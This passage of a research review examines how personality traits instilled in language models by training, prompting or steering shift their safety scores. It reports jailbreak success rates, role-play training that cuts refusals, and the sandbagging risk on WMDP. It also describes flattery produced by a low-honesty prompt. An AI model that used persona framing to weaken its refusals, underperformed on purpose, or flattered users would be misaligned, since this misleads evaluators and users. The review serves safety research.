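- **Judging (J) or perceiving (P):** preferring settled plans or keeping options open.

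### How the models got their types

Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Mindset*, trained the 32 models, starting from Llama-2-7b for English and Baichuan-7b-chat for Chinese. For each instruction in Alpaca, ChatGPT chose the most suitable pair of opposing MBTI letters and wrote two answers, one for each letter. This gave eight sets of answers, one per letter. To make an INFP model, they ran SFT on the I, N, F and P sets, and then on questions and answers in which the model describes its own INFP personality. They then used DPO to favor the answers for each of those four letters over the answers for its opposite.

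The extraversion–introversion pair received the fewest instructions, and few of the finished models were introverted when Zhang and colleagues tested them. Most models matched their intended type on the other pairs, but the scores reported for three Chinese models show that the match could be loose.

| Model trained as | Extraverted | Sensing | Thinking | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFJ | 63% | 55% | 24% | 75% |
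| ESFJ | 79% | 44% | 24% | 71% |
| ISTP | 50% | 47% | 53% | 42% |

All three models scored on the opposite side of 50% for sensing from their intended type, and the INFJ model, which was meant to be introverted, scored as extraverted. In this study, "introverted" therefore usually means less extraverted than the other models.

### Thirty shuffled runs

Language models often pick an option for its position in the list. Zhang and colleagues used the MBTI-M, a questionnaire with two options per question, and checked how far a model's answers agreed when they changed the order of the options. Their measure was Cohen's kappa:

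κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions that the model answers the same way both times and c is the share that chance would produce. If c is 50%, a kappa of 0.1 means that the model repeats only 55% of its answers. Across eleven model families, kappa ran from −0.04 to 0.46 with options numbered 1 and 2, and for eight of the eleven it was lower still with the letters A and B.

Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each model the questionnaire 30 times, shuffling the options each time, and averaged the scores. After 30 runs, the averages no longer depended on the order. Averaging removes a bias toward one position because a model that always took the first option would score near 50% on every pair.

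A stable average need not predict behavior, however. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire scores of twelve instruction-tuned models with their behavior in tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but the small Llama and Qwen models, which are closest in size to the MBTI models, did not.

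### Privacy, fairness and toxicity

Zhang and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, MathQA and ARC, a set of school science questions, and the sixteen models scored about the same within each language. All three are multiple-choice tests, which can miss differences that appear in a model's writing, as MathQA did for Li and colleagues' SFT models.

The safety scores varied much more. Zhang and colleagues measured toxicity with ToxiGen, as the share of output that is toxic, and fairness with StereoSet, which tests for stereotypes about race, religion, profession and gender. They measured privacy with ConfAIde questions, in which the model judges whether a use of personal information violates someone's privacy. The table shows how the scores changed in the Chinese and English models as a trait became stronger.

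| Stronger trait | Privacy | Fairness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion | Better in both | Worse in both | Worse in both |
| Sensing | Better in both | Better in both | Worse in both |
| Feeling | Worse in Chinese, better in English | Worse in Chinese, better in English | Better in both |
| Perceiving | Better in Chinese, worse in English | Better in both | No clear effect |

The effect has the same direction in both languages for eight of eleven combinations, excluding the one with no clear effect. If the directions were random, eight or more would match about 11% of the time, so the agreement is only mild evidence that the links are real. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reversals reflect cultural differences in the training text. But the two sets of models were also trained from different starting models, and either difference could explain a reversal.

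No MBTI letter is safer on all three measures. Introversion, for instance, is associated with better privacy judgments but more toxic output. Assigning HEXACO traits through a prompt alone also changes bias and toxicity, according to *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025).

### Jailbreak success

Zhang and colleagues ran three jailbreak attacks of increasing strength on only the English models, so the Chinese models can't be used to check the results. The table shows how much more often each attack succeeded against more extraverted models, alongside its success rate against Llama-2-7b-chat, which another team measured.

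| Attack | Success against Llama-2-7b-chat | Extra success against more extraverted models |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 6% | 1.46 |
| Stronger | 61% | 10.47 |
| Strongest | 80% | 15.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report the increase in attack success with a percent sign and don't say whether they mean percentage points, though they probably do. If the figure for the weakest attack were a relative increase, it would raise a 6% success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, or about one extra success in 1,100 attempts.

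The gap is wider for stronger attacks, and Zhang and colleagues think this suggests the trait matters more under those attacks. Part of the widening may occur simply because models can't differ much on an attack that nearly always fails. Intuitive and feeling models were also easier to jailbreak than sensing and thinking ones.

Zhang and colleagues use psychology to explain these results. They say extraverted people value interaction and feedback, intuitive people are open to new ideas, and feeling types tend to be agreeable and so more accommodating. Han and colleagues' results make it risky to apply such findings about people to models of this size.

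The study also has no neutral control, such as a Llama-2 model trained on ordinary Alpaca answers. Since harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself, all sixteen models may be easier to jailbreak than their starting model. The jailbreak results only show differences between models trained toward different traits, so they give a developer no reason to think that training an existing model for introversion would make it safer.

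### Alignment and extraversion

Zhang and colleagues also compared eleven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and an aligned version with further training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The aligned version scored higher on extraversion in eight pairs, on sensing in nine and on judging in eight.

The rise in sensing fits alignment's aim of making models safer, since sensing models resisted jailbreaks better than intuitive ones. But alignment also usually raised extraversion, which went with more successful jailbreaks.

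The two findings may be compatible because they come from different kinds of comparison. Alignment teaches refusal directly and may change questionnaire answers as a by-product, so a model can become both more outgoing and harder to jailbreak. The sixteen English models all had the same kind of training, so any link between extraversion and jailbreaks among them involves much smaller differences in safety.

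The conflict may not arise in the models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Llama-2 and two other aligned models built on it, Vicuna-1.5 and Tulu-2, shifted in the opposite direction to most pairs. If this shift includes extraversion, alignment made the Llama-2 family less extraverted, which would be safer according to the jailbreak result.

Two other studies did not confirm that alignment raises extraversion. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, found that it lowers extraversion. They gave models 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations instead of asking them to describe themselves. One question asks what a person who walks to clear their mind should do after finding that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful. Han and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory to six base models and their instruction-tuned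 versions and found no significant change in extraversion (p = 0.74). The three studies used different tests and models, and each compared only a handful of base and aligned pairs, so none of them can settle how alignment affects extraversion.

Lee and colleagues and Han and colleagues do agree that alignment raises agreeableness, yet Zhang and colleagues blame agreeableness for the weakness of feeling models. This tension is firmer than the one over extraversion, but the explanation is probably the same. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can be agreeable about everything else.

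### Steering the finished models

To test whether traits affect safety, Zhang and colleagues changed one letter of a model's personality type at a time, using steering vectors computed from Cui and colleagues' training texts. They moved a Chinese ISTJ model toward ISTP, a Chinese ESFJ model toward ESTJ and an English ENFP model toward ESFP. The move from ISTJ toward ISTP improved privacy by about 43% and fairness by about 10%, both in relative terms. For example, a 43% relative improvement on 34% accuracy, the privacy score of the INFJ and ESFJ models, would give about 49%.

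All three changes improved privacy and fairness but made toxicity worse. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their comparison of models, and eight of the nine results match the predictions based on it. The exception is the ISTJ model's worse toxicity, because the comparison had shown no clear effect of judging or perceiving on toxicity.

However, changing three different letters in three different models had the same side effects, which is suspicious because adding any sufficiently large vector might produce them. Zhang and colleagues limited this risk by rejecting vectors that made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, but they did not try random vectors of the same size. In the sycophancy experiments with added features, random directions sometimes improved refusals as much as the chosen direction did.

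They also ran the experiment in reverse, steering three Chinese models toward better fairness, privacy or toxicity scores and then giving them the questionnaire again. The privacy vector raised the ESFJ model's fairness score by 0.17 and its privacy score by only 0.14, so the vectors were not specific to one kind of safety. Trait scores moved by at most 3.8 points out of 100. The comparison of models predicts a direction for eleven of these shifts. Eight went in that direction, but four of those eight were smaller than one point.

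Zhang and colleagues do not report running jailbreak attacks on the steered models. Attacking an English model before and after making it less extraverted would have tested their jailbreak claim far more directly than comparing sixteen separate models.

### What sixteen related models can show

The sixteen models are a small sample, and they are not independent. An INFP model and an ENFP model, for example, share a starting model, a training recipe and three of their four sets of behavior text. A quirk in the answers ChatGPT wrote for a single letter would affect half of the models.

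The overlap could have been an advantage. For every INFP model there is an ENFP model whose training differs only in the extraversion text and the self-description, and the same holds for the other seven pairs of types. Averaging the eight differences,

effect of E = (1/8) · Σ [ score(E, type) − score(I, type) ]

where the sum runs over the eight combinations of the other three letters, would estimate what training on extraverted text instead of introverted text does to a score. Every other letter would be equally common on both sides. This would be an experiment, since Cui and colleagues assigned the letters.

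Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the models by measured score. For each pair of letters, they kept roughly equal numbers of models from the two extremes. This breaks the balance of the other traits between the groups. If the most extraverted models were mostly feeling types, part of the apparent effect of extraversion would be due to feeling. Choosing models after seeing their scores also makes chance findings more likely, and the study includes 36 comparisons (four traits by three safety measures in each language, and four traits by three attacks). Zhang and colleagues call many differences significant but describe no statistical test.

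Even if the balanced analysis showed that one body of text leads to more jailbreaks than another, the cause might be the length or wording of the answers rather than the trait they were meant to express. Zhang and colleagues note that personality research has trouble separating correlation from causation.

### Trained characters and jailbreaks since 2024

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared far more models in *Beware of Your Po!*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play 95 characters, one model per character, and the average refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. Models trained as villains refused least often. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, while the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The training method was the same for every character, so fine-tuning alone can't explain so wide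 a range. However, "villainous" is a looser label than a trait score, and a villain's lines probably contain more hostile text for the model to copy.

Jailbreaks gave a less tidy result. The table shows the share of requests refused, averaged over ten characters.

| Starting model | Plain harmful requests, before training | After | Jailbreak attempts, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
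| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 45.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 30.4% | 35.9% |

Qwen and Gemma refused fewer plain requests after role-play training but slightly more jailbreak attempts. Zhao and colleagues think the training made the models lose some of the skills that certain attacks depend on. If so, a trait that makes a model less capable can make it look safer. The same problem could affect the MBTI models, which scored equally on multiple-choice tests but may not have been equally good at following long or complicated requests.

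The evidence on agreeableness and jailbreaks is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' feeling models were easier to jailbreak, and Cheung and Yang got their lowest jailbreak rate from low-agreeableness dialogues. But Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, cut jailbreak success by training models to reject 66 statements, such as "I insult people", that describe a disagreeable, careless or unstable person. Their method is adversarial. For each statement x with correct response y, it solves

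min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: loss( g(f(x) + δ), y )

where θ stands for the trained weights, f turns the statement into activations and g turns activations into a response. The inner step searches for the small disturbance δ, no larger than ε, that most strongly pushes the model to agree with the statement. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees anyway.

After 30 training steps, attacks on Qwen3-8B almost never succeeded, even though the training text contained no harmful requests. The model also refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 53%, so some of the gain came from refusing more in general. Adversarial training on actual harmful prompts led to refusals of 99% of these harmless requests.

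Merzouk and colleagues then reversed the answers, training the model to agree that it insults people and to deny that it loves to help others. Its compliance with direct harmful requests also fell, but they didn't test this variant on jailbreaks. Compliance fell again when they paired statements and answers at random, and when they used traits with no obvious link to safety, such as artistic interests and sociability. When direct harmful requests succeeded at most 5% of the time, the model trained on the original 66 statements scored at least 19% higher on a short version of MMLU than any of the variants. The drop in compliance with direct requests therefore doesn't require an agreeable or careful character, but the choice of statements affects how much ability the model keeps. Whether such a character matters for resisting jailbreaks is still unknown. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) also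 uses a trained character as a defense, building a "safe role" into the weights with ordinary SFT. A fair test of that idea would also need a control role of equal length and detail that is unrelated to safety.

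## Experiments that change personality by prompt or steering, without training

Prompting and steering don't change a model's weights, so the model keeps all its knowledge and its scores don't include the general effect of fine-tuning (the term g in the algebra of the three comparisons). Prompting also works on commercial models whose weights are private.

These results may not carry over to trained models. A model prompted to play a careless person can do so by choosing wrong answers, which training on careless people's small talk might not teach. Steering can push activations far outside their usual range, where a model stops working properly regardless of the trait. Prompting and training have already given different results in some comparisons. A warm system prompt raised errors less than warmth training did. Li and colleagues' 8B model scored lower when told to be agreeable than when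 told to be disagreeable, but after training, the agreeable version scored higher.

### Personality from a list of adjectives

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) uses system prompts built from 104 pairs of adjectives that mark the high and low ends of the Big Five traits. The prompt for low conscientiousness tells the model to match a description that begins "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and lists six more adjectives. A "medium" prompt describes someone who is neither high nor low in the trait.

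They tested GPT-4.1, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, and discuss mainly GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama models. Besides MMLU and the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, they used three further tests:

- **ETHICS:** moral judgments in five parts, including commonsense morality and deontology (duties and obligations).
- **WMDP:** questions on knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.
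- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a knowledge question, the user rejects the answer, and the researchers count how often the model changes it.

On a 300-item questionnaire, the low, medium and high prompts moved the targeted trait toward 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, as intended. They also moved traits they didn't target. The careless prompt lowered GPT-4.1's conscientiousness from 4.05 to 1.10 and its agreeableness from 4.13 to 2.85, and raised its neuroticism from 2.47 to 3.85. Some of the effects that Fitz and colleagues attribute to conscientiousness may therefore come from the changes in agreeableness and neuroticism.

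The table shows the main changes from a neutral system prompt, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Safety-related tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | Down 20 to 40 in all three models | Substantial loss |
| High conscientiousness | ETHICS deontology: +3.5 (GPT-4.1), +6.9 (Llama-3-70B), slightly down (Llama-4) | Not singled out |
| High extraversion | TruthfulQA: −4.6 (GPT-4.1), −6.8 (Llama-4), −9.4 (Llama-3) | Little change |
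| High neuroticism | ETHICS commonsense: −10.5 (Llama-3-70B), far less for GPT-4.1 | Not singled out |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism together | ETHICS commonsense: −26.4 (GPT-4.1), −22.0 (Llama-3-70B) | Loss under 3 |
| All five traits medium | TruthfulQA: +3.9 (GPT-4.1) | Negligible change |

The extraversion result is the most likely to hold for trained models. The standard error of the difference between two TruthfulQA runs is about 2 pp, so the two larger drops are well beyond chance and the smallest probably is too. Li and colleagues also found that low extraversion was associated with better scores, and their low-extraversion DPO model scored higher than the original on TruthfulQA. Fitz and colleagues explain the drop by analogy with extraverted people, who care more about the impression they make and deceive more readily for social gain. A simpler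 explanation is that the prompt asks for someone "extremely bold" and "extremely assertive", and a bold speaker repeats popular misconceptions without hesitating.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Fitz also co-wrote, argued that many safety benchmarks mostly track general ability, so developers can present a more capable model as a safer one. Fitz and colleagues add that a prompt can change scores on TruthfulQA or ETHICS while MMLU scores hold steady, so these tests must measure something besides ability. They conclude that researchers shouldn't discard a benchmark merely because its scores rise with scale. The results from the extraversion and three-trait prompts support the claim that the tests measure more than ability. They don't show that differences between two ordinary models come from personality, because those models weren't instructed to behave in opposite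 ways.

The medium prompts are a rough control, since they describe a personality to the model without asking for an extreme. Fitz and colleagues recommend the all-medium prompt as a low-effort safeguard. However, the same prompt raised GPT-4.1's psychopathy score from 1.33 to 2.78 on a questionnaire for the "dark triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The model was probably just answering near the middle of every scale. Its TruthfulQA score also rose under this prompt, so here the questionnaire did not reflect its behavior well.

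### Less able, or careless as instructed

A prompt can't remove knowledge from the weights, so the careless model must still hold the answers it fails to give. Its errors might be random, like an inattentive person's, or it might be choosing answers that suit the character. To help distinguish these explanations, Fitz and colleagues repeated the high- and low-conscientiousness prompts in poetic, academic and childlike wordings, with the adjectives in different orders and with random sampling, then averaged the scores.

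| Measure | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| ETHICS commonsense | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| WMDP biology | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| WMDP chemistry | 73.6% | 68.2% |
| Answers changed after a challenge | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The gaps between the high and low prompts are mostly smaller than the losses of 20 to 40 pp that Fitz and colleagues report against a neutral prompt. One would expect them to be larger, since the high prompt usually scores above the neutral one. The 20 to 40 pp range probably describes the worst tests under the original wording. The size of the MMLU loss is also uncertain. It is 4 pp based on the averages, but almost 15 pp based on a worked example in which Fitz and colleagues compute the effect size they assign to MMLU from scores of 84.6% and 70.0%.

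Suppose that the careless prompt does nothing except make the model guess on a share q of the questions. If s(high) and s(low) are the two scores and c is the score from guessing, then

q = [ s(high) − s(low) ] / [ s(high) − c ]

q is about 7% on MMLU (four options), 11% on WMDP chemistry, and 74% on the commonsense part of ETHICS (two options). No single habit of guessing can explain all three results. The careless prompt must change which answer the model prefers on moral questions, and an irresponsible character might well see nothing wrong in an act that most people would condemn. So most of the loss seems to come from the model playing a character, though this calculation can't rule out a small general loss of care.

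The sycophancy result has an even simpler explanation. The low-conscientiousness description opens with "extremely unsure", and the high one opens with "extremely self-efficacious", meaning confident in one's own abilities. When a model told to be unsure abandons its answer 76% of the time, it is following the instruction. Removing "unsure" from the prompt would show how much of the 47-point gap is due to carelessness.

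WMDP raises a different problem, because a low score means the model gave fewer correct answers to dangerous questions. Fitz and colleagues list it among the tests on which low conscientiousness hurts performance, but someone worried about misuse would count the drop as an improvement if it reflected a real loss of ability. Fitz and colleagues raise the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model scores below its ability. An evaluator who tested the model only with the low-conscientiousness prompt would then underestimate what it could do for a user who removed the prompt.

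GPT-4.1 was the most sensitive to the low-conscientiousness prompt but fairly robust to the others. Fitz and colleagues suggest two explanations. Larger models may be better at playing a role, or they may depend on learned habits of self-regulation that fail when the model is told to be careless. One could test which explanation is right by keeping the careless prompt and asking the model which answer a careful expert would choose. If the model was playing a role, it should recover nearly all of its score.

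The combined prompt contains the same ten adjectives for low conscientiousness, yet it lowered MMLU by less than 3 pp, which is hard to explain if carelessness destroys ability. Dilution may be the reason, since those ten are only a third of the prompt's 31 adjectives. The others include "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", which the list counts as low agreeableness, so a model that does badly on moral questions under this prompt is following its instructions. The practical warning from Fitz and colleagues still holds, because an attacker who controls the system prompt can spoil a model's moral judgment while preserving its competence. But the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning on disagreeable small talk, which contains no instruction to be immoral.

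For conscientiousness, the effect has the same direction in Li and colleagues' trained models as with prompting. The trait gap in those models ranged from 4 to almost 15 percentage points, so a developer can't predict its size from a prompting experiment.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering side by side

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods directly on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The 2025 NeurIPS listings include the same experiment under the title *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*.

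The prompts showed the model example answers for all five traits and then asked it to adopt one trait strongly. Fine-tuning trained a rank-64 LoRA add-on for each trait, with two passes through the data. Steering, which was tried only on Gemma, used a vector computed from high-trait and low-trait answers, with a search for the layer and strength that expressed the trait best. All three methods aimed at the high end of each trait, so there is no gap between high and low to compute. Every score is a change from the baseline for the same model and method.

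The tests were 350 MMLU questions from seven subjects, 53 tasks from GAIA (a benchmark for general assistants that requires several steps of reasoning) and BBQ, a test of social bias. Handa and colleagues used the BBQ questions whose text gives too little information, so that the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

S = (1 − a) · (2b/n − 1)

where a is the share of correct answers, n is the number of answers other than "unknown" and b is the number of those that follow the stereotype. A model that is right 60% of the time and follows the stereotype in three quarters of its other answers scores 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. Negative scores mean that the errors run against the stereotype.

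The changes below are averaged over the five traits. Trait expression is the gain in a classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average size of the change in bias, ignoring its sign, because bias can move in either direction.

| Model and method | Trait expression | MMLU | GAIA | Size of change in BBQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompting | +0.69 | −7 pp | +8 pp | 2.7 |
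| Gemma, fine-tuning | +0.74 | −7 pp | −6 pp | 12.9 |
| Gemma, steering | +0.39 | −26 pp | −7 pp | 17.7 |
| Llama, prompting | +0.65 | −2 pp | −2 pp | 6.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | +0.75 | −1 pp | +2 pp | 8.9 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that prompting gives strong traits with little loss of performance, that fine-tuning gives the strongest traits but degrades performance, and that steering lies in between. Their scores support the claim about prompting better than the claims about fine-tuning and steering. Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's MMLU score no more than prompting did, and on Llama the effects of both methods could be due to chance. Steering lowered MMLU scores by far the most and produced the weakest traits. The evidence that fine-tuning degrades performance comes from Gemma's GAIA results, where prompting gained about four tasks and fine-tuning lost about three. These were single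 runs, and each task is worth almost 2 percentage points.

The averages conceal large differences between traits. The next table gives the changes for Gemma.

| Trait | MMLU: prompting | MMLU: fine-tuning | MMLU: steering | BBQ: prompting | BBQ: fine-tuning | BBQ: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −7 pp | −9 pp | −3 pp | +1.9 | +22.3 | −1.9 |
| Conscientiousness | −7 pp | +1 pp | −43 pp | −1.1 | −12.4 | +22.1 |
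| Extraversion | −6 pp | 0 pp | −14 pp | −2.7 | −9.4 | +5.1 |
| Agreeableness | −7 pp | −13 pp | −45 pp | −0.3 | −6.0 | −29.7 |
| Neuroticism | −8 pp | −15 pp | −25 pp | +7.3 | −14.3 | −29.7 |

If a trait itself affected bias, prompting and fine-tuning for that trait should change bias in the same direction. They do so only for agreeableness, where the change from prompting is close to zero. On Llama, the directions differ even for agreeableness, with −2.4 for prompting and +16.4 for fine-tuning. The effect of a personality prompt on a small model's bias is therefore almost useless for predicting the effect of fine-tuning for the same personality.

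Prompting lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 6 to 8 pp whichever trait Handa and colleagues asked for, apparently because the prompt was long, full of examples and gave the model a role to play. Fine-tuning did not lower the score for conscientiousness or extraversion, but lowered it by 13 to 15 pp for agreeableness and neuroticism. With 350 questions, the standard error of a score is about 2.7 pp, so those two losses are probably real. The agreeableness loss is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, in which the high-agreeableness 70B model beat the low-agreeableness one on MMLU after SFT, but both scored below the original.

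Steering Gemma for agreeableness lowered its MMLU score by 45 percentage points. This probably put it below the 25% expected from guessing, since it would otherwise have had to start at 70% or higher, and models with 2 billion parameters seldom score that high. The likely reason is that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Handa and colleagues report that its text stayed coherent, but they chose the steering strength based on how well it expressed the trait, not how well the model answered questions.

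In their experiments on emotions, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025, *Psychological Steering in LLMs*) count incoherent text as a failure of the method, not an effect of the emotion. They keep only settings whose text GPT-4o rates at least 4 out of 5 for fluency. The best settings on Llama-3.1-8B compare as follows:

| Method | Open-ended replies that show the emotion | Self-reports that name it | Fluency |
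|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Vector at all layers, moderate strength | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector at all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

The strongest steering vector made the model express the emotion better than any prompt did, but the text was nearly unreadable. With the moderate vector, the model wrote fluent, emotional replies but almost never picked the matching emotion from a list. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would conclude that steering had failed. Prompted models do well on both the written replies and the questionnaire, perhaps because a model can read the name of the emotion in its prompt and repeat it.

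Banayeeanzade and colleagues also measured side effects. Joy made models less robust to false claims planted in a prompt, less careful about privacy and more biased in their preferences. Anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak private information. In both the joy result and the warmth study, a pleasant manner went with weaker resistance to falsehood, but joy is a passing emotion and these models had not been trained to be friendly.

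### Bias, toxicity and flattery

*Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (EMNLP, November 2025) covers larger models and both ends of each trait. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with descriptions of high and low scorers on the six HEXACO traits. The models then answered all 29,246 of BBQ's ambiguous questions and continued 1,199 sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic text. A classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 100.

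| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: toxicity | Llama: toxicity | Qwen: toxicity | GPT-4o-mini: BBQ bias | Llama: BBQ bias | Qwen: BBQ bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 | 1.55 | 1.50 | −0.07 |
| High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 0.54 | 1.54 | −0.36 |
| Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 | 3.39 | 6.41 | 1.85 |
| Low honesty-humility | 11.9 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 2.49 | 2.72 | −0.39 |

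Agreeableness has the clearest effect, and its effect on toxicity is large and consistent across all three models. The bias scores are small by comparison, but they are averages over eleven kinds of bias, some with opposite signs, so they can hide large differences between kinds. With no personality prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored +8.3 on religion and −6.6 on socioeconomic status. Llama's average of 6.41 for low agreeableness includes a rise on disability from 6.0 to 15.9.

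Of the 36 combinations of model and personality prompt, 30 produced less toxicity than the same model without a prompt, including all three for low extraversion. Some of the benefit that the researchers credit to agreeable or extraverted personalities therefore probably comes from having a described character at all. Comparing high with low agreeableness avoids this problem because both prompts describe a character, and the gap is still more than 20 points in every model.

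Models prompted to be low in honesty-humility wrote the most positive text in a further test on ordinary sentence openings. Between 86% and 94% of their continuations counted as positive, compared with 22% to 35% without a prompt. They did this by flattering. In one test sentence, a speaker complains about anyone who calls him out. GPT-4o-mini prompted to be disagreeable called such a person an "absolute fool", while the low-honesty version called the person an "absolute genius". The first answer scored 61.2 for toxicity and the second 2.4. An automatic toxicity score can't detect insincerity, and the researchers advise against using low honesty-humility to reduce toxicity.

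The toxicity classifier scores gentle and flattering text alike, so a low score doesn't show which of the two a warm or agreeable model is producing. Only a test in which the user is mistaken can distinguish them.

### Disagreeable judges

Agreeableness has the opposite effect when the task is to judge. Search engines need labels for each document's relevance to a query, and researchers increasingly have language models supply them. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models prompts for the high and low end of each Big Five trait. Each model rated documents from 0 to 3 and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that Zhang and colleagues used for shuffled questionnaires.

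Prompting for low agreeableness most consistently improved agreement with the human labels compared with using no personality prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised DeepSeek-V3's kappa from 0.275 to 0.308 on one collection and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.246 to 0.283 on another. Other traits worked best in some cases. High conscientiousness was best for GPT-4o on one collection (0.306 to 0.325), and high neuroticism raised Llama-3-8B's very low kappa on another from 0.064 to 0.139.

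Most of these gains are small, and agreement remained far too low for the models to replace human judges. Chen and colleagues think a critical attitude helps the model distinguish degrees of relevance. Alternatively, the unprompted models may rate too generously and a disagreeable prompt may only lower every rating, in which case a fixed correction to the scores would work as well.

Low conscientiousness, which did so much damage in Fitz and colleagues' tests, gave the best-calibrated confidence. Models were less often sure of wrong answers, without losing too much confidence in right ones. High conscientiousness made models confident when they were right but did too little to reduce overconfidence when they were wrong. A careless character may simply express less certainty, which would help any model that is usually overconfident.

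Chen and colleagues also used the ratings and confidence values from all eleven conditions (ten personalities and the default) as inputs to a conventional classifier. After training on 10% of a new collection, it outperformed the best single personality on the rest. Combining several judges tends to help whatever their personalities, so this gain isn't strong evidence that the personalities themselves helped.

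### Early steering methods and the direction of effects

*ControlLM* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2024) steered models toward chosen traits and reported better reasoning and question answering when it strengthened conscientiousness and friendliness. Handa and colleagues' steering for conscientiousness lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 43 percentage points, so the gain reported in *ControlLM* may depend heavily on the model and the strength of the steering vector. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2024) introduced Personality Activation Search (PAS), which adjusts selected activations to match an individual's questionnaire answers.

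| Study | Trait | Method | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitz and colleagues | Low conscientiousness | Prompt | Lower TruthfulQA, ETHICS and MMLU; far more answers abandoned under challenge |
| Fitz and colleagues | High extraversion | Prompt | Lower TruthfulQA; MMLU about the same |
| Fitz and colleagues | Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | Prompt | Much lower ETHICS; MMLU nearly unchanged |
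| Handa and colleagues | High level of each Big Five trait | Prompt, fine-tuning | Lower average MMLU on Gemma, little change on Llama; direction of bias differs by method |
| Handa and colleagues | High level of each Big Five trait | Steering (Gemma only) | Large MMLU losses for most traits |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Joy | Emotion steering | Less resistance to false claims; weaker privacy awareness |
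| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Anger | Emotion steering | More toxicity; fewer leaks of private information |
| *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* | Low agreeableness | Prompt | More toxicity and more bias |
| *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* | Low honesty-humility | Prompt | Flattery, with lower toxicity on provocative sentences |
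| Chen and colleagues | Low agreeableness | Prompt | Closer agreement with human relevance labels |
| Chen and colleagues | Low conscientiousness | Prompt | Better-calibrated confidence |
| Weng and colleagues | High conscientiousness and friendliness | Steering | Better reasoning and question answering |

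## Explanations of why a change of personality changes other behavior

Training models for warmth increased their factual errors, prompting them to be careless lowered their scores on moral questions, and training them to invent facts weakened their refusals. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations for why such changes affect other behavior. More than one may hold for the same model, but each leads to a prediction that existing experiments can check.

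| Explanation | Source of the side effect | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence in human text | In what people write, kind words often come with softened truths | Accuracy falls most where people soften truths, and a warm prompt alone lowers it |
| Character inference | Training moves the model toward the kind of speaker who would have written the training text | New behavior suits that speaker, even on subjects absent from the training |
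| Shared internal directions | The trait and the other behavior overlap in the model's activations | The side effect grows with the overlap and disappears without it |
| Side effects of tuning itself | Any fine-tuning disturbs instruction following, answer format or length | Neutral training does the same harm, and the harm depends on the test's format |
| The human parallel | Models reproduce links between personality and ability that exist in people | Trait gaps have the same signs and order as in people |

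### Co-occurrence in human text

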